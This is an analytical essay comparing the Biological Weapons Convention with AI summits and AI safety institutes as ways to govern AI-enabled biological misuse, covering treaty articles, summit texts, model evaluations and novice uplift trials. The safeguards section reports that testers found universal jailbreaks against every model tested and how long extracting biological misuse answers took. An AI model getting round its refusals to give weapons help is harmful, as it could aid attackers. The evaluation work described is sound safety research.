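# Should AI safety institutes and AI summits, rather than the Biological Weapons Convention, handle AI-enabled biological misuse?

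## What does the treaty cover, and what have the AI summits said about biological weapons?

AI models may help people develop biological weapons. Governments can address that risk through the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, or through the AI summits that began in 2023 and the government institutes that test AI models. The question is whether the summits and institutes should handle the risk instead of the BWC.

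### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons, leaving countries free to make and store them. The BWC has only 15 articles. Nearly every country has joined it; the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 states parties (the countries bound by the treaty) and four more that have signed without ratifying.

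Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each state party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of kinds and in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban extends to weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile ends. The treaty does not list forbidden agents. Instead, it applies a test based on purpose, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion. For example, a state may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

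The treaty's test is purpose, so the technique makes no difference. States parties have confirmed this several times at their Review Conferences, the meetings held roughly every five years at which they can make decisions for the treaty as a whole. In 1986 they concluded that the treaty covers all relevant scientific developments, current and future, according to a United Nations paper on the history of these meetings. The 2006 wording, which appears in the United Nations' *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011), is more explicit. It covers agents "naturally or artificially created or altered", whatever the method of production, and applies Article I to advances in the life sciences and in "other fields of science relevant to the Convention". On that reading, the treaty prohibits a virus designed by an AI model if it is made as a weapon.

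The treaty plainly covers a weapon that somebody makes with an AI model's help, but it has no specific rule about building, testing or releasing the model. Article I bans agents, toxins and the means of using them, and a chatbot is none of these. A company that trains a chatbot for general use also has a peaceful purpose.

Two further articles concern private persons. Under Article III, states parties may not assist, encourage or induce anyone to acquire biological weapons, and the 2006 conference agreed that "anyone" includes recipients below the level of the state. Article IV obliges each state party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and wherever else it has jurisdiction or control. Because the treaty binds governments, its bans apply to a terrorist or a company only through the national law that a government passes to carry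 out this duty.

Article IV requires states parties to pass domestic legislation, a requirement for which UNODA (2023), in its *Guide to Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention*, found no direct precedent in earlier arms limitation treaties. Every state party needs its own laws because the treaty prescribes no criminal penalties and assigns no authority to police transfers. In 2006 the states parties called for criminal laws that would also apply to acts abroad by "natural or legal persons" of their nationality, where their constitutions allow it. Legal persons can include companies, such as AI developers. But there is no agreed checklist of the measures that Article IV requires, so governments could disagree about whether those measures include safeguards on AI models.

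UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, overlaps with the BWC but binds all UN members, including the few that have not joined the treaty. It forbids states to support non-state actors, meaning people or groups acting without a state's lawful authority, who try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to pass and enforce laws against such attempts, and to keep domestic controls over the materials involved. A Security Council committee tracks how each country implements the resolution. The 2006 Review Conference described the resolution as consistent with the BWC, and according to UNODA's guide, one set of national laws can serve both.

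The treaty has a small staff and budget. Its negotiators gave it no secretariat in 1972, and it went without one for three decades. The Review Conference of December 2006 created an Implementation Support Unit, which opened the following August with a staff of three, according to UN Geneva's *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007). By 2023 the unit had a staff of four. An article published by IDSA (2023), an Indian defence research institute, put the whole BWC budget for that year at $2.1 million, which paid for the unit and all the treaty's meetings.

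The treaty also has no verification system, meaning an agreed way to check whether members comply. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes three existing layers of compliance (one legally binding, one politically binding and one voluntary) and calls verification a fourth, "elusive" layer. Without verification, each state party uses its own resources to judge whether the others comply. Under Article VI, a state that suspects a breach can ask the Security Council to investigate. States parties are also supposed to submit yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, but the 2006 conference noted that only a limited number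 did so.

Part of the difficulty is technical, because the equipment and organisms needed for a weapon are largely those of ordinary medicine and industry. Counting materials helps inspectors with other weapons of mass destruction, but it helps much less with organisms, which can multiply. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, accepts in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that people often call the treaty weak for these reasons. But he argues that biological weapons did not spread in the way many commentators had feared, and he gives the BWC a major part of the credit. The treaty's effect is hard to prove, since nobody can observe the last fifty years without it. Still, the lack of inspectors alone cannot settle how much the ban has been worth.

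### Bletchley and Seoul

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks; several have since changed their names. The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh lists three original ambitions for the series. Governments wanted firmer scientific agreement about the risks of the most capable models, which led to the International AI Safety Report. They also wanted a venue where companies would present and improve their safety plans, and more cooperation on dangers that cross borders.

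*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, was the first agreed summit text. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to it. It covers "frontier" AI, chiefly the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, but also specialised models that could cause harm. The signatories wrote that they were "especially concerned" by risks "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and that serious, even catastrophic, harm could result, either deliberately or by accident. The declaration does not name biological weapons or the BWC.

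The passage on how to respond to such risks matters more for the choice between institutions. The signatories resolved to identify the risks, understand them and "as appropriate act, through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", including future AI summits. The phrase "existing international fora" appears four times in about two pages. The declaration has no legal force, and diplomats often use such phrases to avoid disputes over jurisdiction. Even so, the plain meaning is that the summits would join the bodies already at work, the most obvious of which, for biological weapons, is the BWC.

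The language became much more exact six months later, at the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. There, 27 countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In paragraph 1.3, the ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. This is the summit text that deals directly with biological misuse, the deliberate use of AI to help make or use a biological weapon.

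In that phrase, "meaningfully assist" implies a comparison. A model that only repeats what a library already offers gives no meaningful help, so someone has to measure how much better people do with the model than without it, a difference researchers call uplift. "Non-state actors" limits the concern to terrorist groups and lone individuals. The phrase leaves out a government that used AI in a secret biological weapons programme, which Article I of the BWC clearly covers.

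In the next sentence of paragraph 1.3, the ministers affirmed "the continuing importance of acting consistently with relevant international law", and gave as examples the BWC, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540. Resolution 1540 is relevant to the worry about non-state actors because the Security Council wrote it to address them. Three paragraphs later, the ministers said the AI safety institutes are to share good practice and test data, and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. They thus treated the treaties as law already in force and the institutes as a source of technical knowledge.

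China did not sign the Seoul statement. The UK government noted in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* that Chinese officials took part in the discussions. Brazil and Ireland, which were both at Bletchley, did not sign either, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The most specific text on AI and biological weapons that governments have agreed at the summits therefore lacks the signature of one of the two leading AI powers.

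### The promise of risk thresholds

The ministers in Seoul also planned to identify risk thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model poses severe risk unless somebody adds safeguards. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government presented this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds, and its press release listed biological and chemical weapons first among the examples. A shared threshold would have given governments a common standard for how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

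Companies and governments made separate promises at Seoul. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said companies would set risk thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together on where risks become severe. Sixteen companies signed the company promise. They agreed to publish frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Companies did present such frameworks in Paris, but according to RUSI they did so away from the summit, in hotels that participants had hastily booked.

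Governments seem to have let their half of the Seoul promises lapse. The Seoul signatories do not appear to have published a joint proposal on thresholds before the Paris summit, and the Paris statement contains none. Before the summit, *Policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, from the European think tank CFG, quoted the Seoul promise among the challenges it thought governments had still to address. Afterwards, an opinion piece in the Deccan Herald, *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, complained that the summit should have produced clearer capability thresholds that would trigger further audits. Individual governments may have worked on thresholds in private, but the only public ones to come out of the Seoul promises were those that companies wrote for themselves.

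### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

France renamed the third meeting the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus to investment and innovation. A leaked draft of the final text barely mentioned the risks of AI, according to *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The final text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), contains nothing on biological weapons or the BWC. It opens with a note that, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", it "relates to civil applications and use of AI only". This excluded military programmes, which carried out the largest biological weapons efforts of the twentieth century.

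The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security. Washington's reasons were less clear. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports speculation that it objected partly to the language on diversity and inclusivity, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Several other countries from the Bletchley group also did not sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had hoped that the Bletchley agenda would survive, concluded that later summits should not try to revive it. He wanted security risks to be handled in separate channels, with a narrower focus and closer ties to technical and security experts.

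The next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, regained the missing signatures. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reproduces the declaration in full and reports that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States, China, the EU and the UK. The declaration contains very little about danger. Its seven themes range from access to computing resources to energy efficiency. Under "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and took up a voluntary platform for sharing tools and benchmarks. The declaration does not mention biological weapons, the BWC, risk thresholds or the AI safety institutes.

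The institutes continued their testing throughout, which suggests that governments still cared about biological misuse, but the summits no longer had a common public position on it. The Seoul statement remains the only detailed one, and the text with the most signatures covers the subject least.

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. In *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and names two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The government hopes for partnerships and joint approaches that outlast the meeting, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported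 that Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, also wants to press for developing countries to take part. These plans do not mention biological weapons, but the second priority could cover them, and the organisers have kept the agenda open to new developments.

The BWC's Tenth Review Conference is due the same year, and the treaty names Geneva as the place for such meetings. In mid-December 2026, the states parties are to choose the conference's dates. The Swiss government expects the summit's main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs, well over twice the BWC's entire budget for 2023.

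Governments did not claim in any of these four texts that the summits would replace the treaty. At Bletchley they promised to work through existing bodies, and at Seoul they affirmed the BWC in the same paragraph that described the danger. The New Delhi participants placed their work "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives". Replacing the treaty would also require the summits to widen their remit, since the BWC is primarily concerned with state weapons programmes and the Paris note excludes military uses of AI. The summit declarations give the AI bodies no mandate to take over from the treaty, so the case for their doing so must rest on what those bodies can do.

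## What do the AI safety institutes do about biological misuse, and what has the evidence shown?

### The British and American institutes

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes by executive decision, without passing a law. Both institutes test AI models for biological misuse.

Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million of public money. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its staff at roughly 100, including weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. The BWC's support unit has only a small fraction of that number. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute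 had evaluated more than 30 advanced models by December 2025.

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would leave aside bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons. If anything, the change favoured the biological work. The institute still has a team for chemical and biological risks, which published two new studies in October 2026.

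The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that mostly writes voluntary standards. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in its first budget, for 2024. According to NIST, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

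Biological risk remained part of the work after both renamings. Under the mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", an awkward duty for a body that might take on a shared international risk. The centre gets much of its biological expertise from other organisations. According to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the American AI plan of July 2025 has the centre work with agencies that know about biological risks. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity non-profit, has a contract to develop biological threat evaluations for it.

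Both institutes need a company's consent to test a model before release. The British institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it added agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. The American centre signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026 and renegotiated its earlier ones, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These agreements allow testing before and after release. The US administration did not disclose the terms, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, requires no such agreement, and the American centre has assessed several Chinese ones this way.

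### The international network

In November 2024 the American government hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its recent work is mostly about how to evaluate AI. It has published a list of key practices and open questions, and it met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work.

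The network does not appear to have published any joint test on biology. In its July 2025 exercise, members tested AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Part of the reason may be that a good biological test contains questions and answers that could help someone make a weapon, and ten governments may not want to share these with each other.

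In late 2024, Britain and the United States jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and both tests covered biology. But their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 covered only cyberattacks.

### How a biological evaluation works

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous or help a person do it. The fullest public account of biological evaluations is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, which covers models released up to October of that year.

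Testers start by asking models questions. The British institute wrote two private sets for this, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 1.6 times as high as they did, or roughly 61%.

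The gap between models and human experts was larger on questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Experts scored 44% on the biological questions, and the best models did almost 90% better. In mid-2025, models also began to outperform experts at diagnosing problems from photographs, such as those of contaminated samples. A beginner would have these kinds of problems, and until shortly before then, a PhD student in the right laboratory gave far better advice on them than the models did.

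For longer tasks, the institute asks a model to write a full protocol, meaning step-by-step laboratory instructions, and other AI models grade it out of ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks something essential. Scientists then carried out some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the grades. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024. They could find the data needed for a DNA design task by themselves, but still struggled to complete the task from beginning to end.

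None of this involves people who want a model's help, so the institute also runs trials comparing novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet. In one trial, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for a virology procedure. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more did better. But it gives no sample size or success rate for the laboratory tasks, and more motivated participants may have both consulted the model more and worked harder.

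The last part of the testing covers safeguards, which are meant to make a model refuse to reveal dangerous information. Testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the refusals that works for many different requests. They have found one in every system they have tested, though the effort required has grown considerably. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers to biological misuse requests from one model, and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. A successful jailbreak does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the answers may be wrong or useless to a novice.

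Safeguards can also change after a test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeatedly tests models from ten developers on 542 prompts written by specialists, some hazardous and some harmless. Most models' results were steady between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. An evaluation before release would have missed this improvement, and would also miss a change for the worse.

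After testing, the institute reports to the developer. Its team for chemical and biological risks shares findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). The public learns less, because the institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks and mostly leaves model names out of its published charts.

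The newest British evaluation concerns biological AI tools, models trained on biological data for tasks such as protein design. Some developers keep part of a tool secret to prevent misuse. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents that write software could rebuild such tools from limited descriptions. The agents had training data, fixed time and computing power, and no internet. The tools included two published ones and one whose code is closed, and the researchers scored each copy on data it had not seen. The agents reproduced some tools well but had little success with a highly complex one. Some agents may have memorized the published code during their training. The companion study, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), found that removing dangerous data before training weakens the targeted abilities of protein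 models, though further training may restore them.

The American centre has published far less about biology. For its part of the 2024 joint tests, it used LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Its best-known reports since then deal with Chinese models and cyberattacks. Its newest publication on biology is a draft guide to running uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

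### The International AI Safety Report

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review commissioned at the Bletchley summit. The British institute coordinated the interim version, published in May 2024. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The report assesses evidence but does not recommend policy, so it takes no position on whether the BWC or the institutes should be in charge.

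The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, counted biological attacks among the malicious uses of general-purpose models. It reported that new models could write better technical instructions for making pathogens and toxins than people with PhDs could. Its main evidence was a test of OpenAI's o1, in which evaluators rated the model's plans above the experts' 72% of the time. Bengio and his colleagues questioned how much this would help a novice, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and they noted that much of the relevant research is secret.

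An update in October 2025 reported that several developers had put extra safeguards on their latest models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The February 2026 edition repeated this finding and added that one model had outperformed 94% of specialists at solving problems in virology protocols. But it said it was still hard to tell how far practical obstacles would hold an attacker back. Over the three publications, the evidence of what models know became much stronger, but it remained unclear what people could do with that knowledge.

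### What do the scores measure?

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, which limits what they can show about biological misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that biological benchmarks test factual knowledge and short tasks on a computer. Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, the manual and visual skills that people learn through practice. Nor can a benchmark show whether a beginner would know what to ask or recognise a bad answer. The American centre is also cautious about the method, and wrote in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

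Uplift trials can answer part of this objection. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using models with novices using only the internet on benchmark questions. After statistical adjustment, the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. On a hard virology test, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. So novices can get expert knowledge from a model, at least for work done entirely on a computer.

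Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals cannot explain the result.

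Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, against five without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference on any single task among all participants. Those with models generally got further, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded against 55.3% of the others, but this difference just missed significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

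The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but also a doubling, which would be serious if the task were part of making a weapon. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help.

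It also does not establish that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis for SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for a task in which they had to choose the right DNA pieces and then join them. In the original count, 56 people with models had asked for the right pieces and only 12 had finished the task, which suggested that most of them failed at the hands-on lab work. But many had asked for both right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate for the lab work was 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

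The people who chose correctly may also have been more able, so 41% could overstate how well the others would have done had they chosen correctly. Even so, bad advice from the models explains part of the failure, and developers can fix that. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and expect future trials to show more uplift. Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of comparable size with these newer models. The benchmark scores exaggerated what a novice could do in 2025, but the best available trial tested models that developers have since replaced several times.

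### When a model fails

If the British institute finds that a new model gives real help with a biological weapon, it can tell the developer, ministers and the security services, and it can publish a warning, but it cannot forbid the release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the findings as a way to inform policy and guide work with companies, which is an advisory role. The advice seems to have some effect, since companies work with the institute to fix the weaknesses it finds, and biological safeguards have improved more than most. But the companies had their own reasons to improve them, so it is hard to say how much the institute contributed.

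The American centre is in a similar position. In May 2026 the White House was considering an executive order that would have required approval before a model's release, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The administration did not reveal what controls, if any, would follow a bad test result. On 29 September President Trump and leading companies instead signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its timetable, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor may give a company's board an unfavourable opinion, but the accord is voluntary and gives nobody the legal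 power to stop a release.

The European Union is also a member of the network, and under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU. The Commission has less experience of biological testing than the institute in London, which has published the most but for now can only advise. The Commission's AI Office has hired a consortium that includes SecureBio to develop the evaluations.

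## Why might AI-specific bodies fit better than a biology treaty?

Governments have shown a preference for AI-specific bodies mainly through their spending and hiring. The British institute alone has roughly 25 times as many staff as the treaty's support unit had in 2023, and its budget is also much larger. This does not show that any government wants to replace the treaty, since testing models costs more than holding meetings and the institute also works on cyberattacks and other risks. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biological weapons and health security threats* reports that in 2025 the United States urged other countries to join an American-led AI verification initiative meant to improve the treaty's monitoring and enforcement.

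In August 2026, Richard Guthrie of CBW Events heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum might do more than the BWC to control biological weapons. But the alternative he found obvious was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has nothing to do with AI. The practical case for the AI bodies is that they work faster, can test unreleased models, concentrate on individuals and small groups, and should find it easier to agree because they have fewer members.

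### Speed

Developers release new models every few months, while the BWC's Review Conferences take place about every five years. The British institute has reported on models within about two months of their release, which no BWC body could have done.

The ban does not need updating as AI advances, because Article I covers any biological weapon, however it is designed. States parties do need a current understanding of which tools matter and what governments should do about them. The summits have not agreed on this quickly either, as the lapsed Seoul promise on risk thresholds showed. The AI bodies' advantage in speed therefore comes from the institutes' testing rather than the summits' diplomacy.

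The BWC Working Group is the best test of how fast the states parties can change anything. The 2022 Review Conference set it up to propose ways of strengthening the treaty, 21 years after talks on a verification protocol stopped. OpenAI released ChatGPT while that conference was meeting. The group had 15 working days a year to cover seven subjects, including verification, national laws and scientific developments. The conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025.

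When the December 2025 session on the Biological Weapons Convention ran out of time, delegates had reached page 21 of the chair's 29-page draft report and agreed about half of the text, according to CBW Events. The annual Meeting of States Parties then also ended without substantive agreement, and SIPRI describes both meetings as deadlocked over procedure. The chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, called an extra session for February 2026. On its fourth day, the Russian delegation suggested that this was only a "first reading" of the text, which Meyer firmly rejected, according to Guthrie's *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (CBW Events, 2026).

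Progress was much faster after that. The draft uses green for text that delegates have formally agreed and yellow for text they have agreed only informally. By the end of the August 2026 session, 93.5% of it was green or yellow. But even the green paragraphs are provisional. Any state party can block the report, and if the group does not adopt all of it, no state has to stand by the parts it accepted. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding", according to a United Nations transcript.

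The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that AI and other advances make it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons, and that the treaty has no permanent body to assess such developments (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The Meeting of States Parties follows on 14 to 16 December.

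If the group adopts the report, the 2027 Review Conference will decide what to do with it. Meyer warned in August that the group might have to find a way for that conference to put the decisions into effect immediately. Otherwise, they could be delayed until the next conference, in 2032. Even if they take effect in 2027, the states parties will have taken about five years to create a body that can advise them on science. The argument from speed is therefore right about new decisions, but it doesn't apply to the convention's existing ban.

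### Access and skill

The British institute can test a model before release if the company agrees. The BWC has no laboratory or staff for such work, so its delegates depend on what companies and governments choose to tell them.

The states parties' main answer to the problems of speed and expertise is the science advisory mechanism, a standing body that would advise them on science and technology. The International Science Council (2025), which represents scientific organisations, called for a dedicated body of this kind. The plan appears in the BWC's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), and delegates have since amended it.

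The mechanism would have two permanent parts. Every state party could nominate one expert to a large Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and survey the chosen topics. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would then study the same topics in more depth at two three-day meetings. Members of both would serve as individuals, not as government representatives, generally for three years. For a narrow technical question, the states parties could also set up a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including outsiders. Its chair could invite further experts from industry, which would give AI developers a way to contribute.

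Under the 2025 draft, the Review Group would meet within 90 days of the annual Meeting of States Parties, and the committee would meet later in the year. Governments could therefore ask a question one December and have an answer by the next. Delegates agreed in August 2026 that the Review Group would report to states parties every year and that each Review Conference would receive a compilation of five years' work. A yearly report is slower than a test before release, but it is a large improvement on a review every five years.

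The mechanism would do less to improve access. The draft adds three full-time staff to the support unit and pays for meetings, but provides no laboratory and no right to examine a company's model. The experts could explain what published tests mean for the treaty and compare results from several countries, but they could not check whether an institute's or a company's results were correct.

The experts' independence is also uncertain. Governments would nominate them, and in February delegates were still considering whether a government could replace its expert if that person left. Guthrie thought this option had overtones of experts acting as government representatives. Both permanent parts would adopt their reports by consensus, although the reports would include minority views. At a UNIDIR discussion of the plan, speakers with experience of other advisory bodies said that openly recording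 dissent can be more useful than forcing agreement. They also agreed that the mechanism should only advise, and the draft gives it no authority over policy.

### The trial run in Trieste

Scientists have already tried out a scientific advisory mechanism for the convention, with AI as the subject. On 27 and 28 February 2024, 38 participants from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, to simulate a meeting of the smaller expert body. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 national academies, organised the exercise and describes it in *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*. A larger online meeting the previous November had narrowed down the questions, much as the Review Group would. In Trieste, the participants heard three briefings, then split into two groups to discuss how AI could help or harm biotechnology, international cooperation and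 security.

The participants agreed that chatbots and biological design tools were highly relevant to the BWC. Protein design worried them most, because a tool that helps design a drug might also help design a toxin, and they thought a temporary working group should examine it. They also proposed a primer on AI for diplomats. But they noted that AI produces only digital designs, and that turning a design into a weapon still takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. Some participants feared that attention to AI would draw effort away from older and more probable threats.

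The exercise showed that scientists from countries whose governments are at odds can agree on a description of the problem in two days. One of the two rapporteurs came from the Pasteur Institute of Iran, and Iran is one of two countries Guthrie names as raising objections in recent Working Group sessions. But the organisers chose the participants, nobody had to defend a national position, and the group did not attempt any recommendations. A real committee would have to produce findings that governments might dislike.

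The group's findings also went out of date quickly. One limit it listed for protein design tools was that they did not scale up to more complex systems such as viruses. In August 2026 Meyer opened the Working Group's session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The researchers had made them to attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. A yearly report could have kept governments informed of such changes, while a single study for a Review Conference could have been out of date before the conference began. The Trieste participants themselves doubted that any form of oversight would keep pace with AI.

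### Individuals and small groups

The ministers in Seoul were worried about non-state actors, and a treaty between governments seems poorly suited to preventing misuse by an individual using a chatbot. The institutes study this case directly in their trials with novices.

Article IV of the treaty requires each government to stop the banned activities, whoever carries them out. Someone who starts making a biological weapon with a model's help can go to prison under a criminal law that a government has passed to meet this duty. An AI safety institute cannot arrest or prosecute anyone. Because it works with the companies that build the models, it has no more contact with a would-be attacker than the BWC's support unit does.

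Article IV does not specify what governments must require of those companies, and the BWC Working Group draft only partly fills this gap. It says that states parties should take national circumstances into account when developing measures against the deliberate misuse of biology arising from "emerging and converging technologies", a phrase broad enough to include AI. But a government could outlaw making biological weapons, put no duties on AI developers, and still say that it had followed the recommendation.

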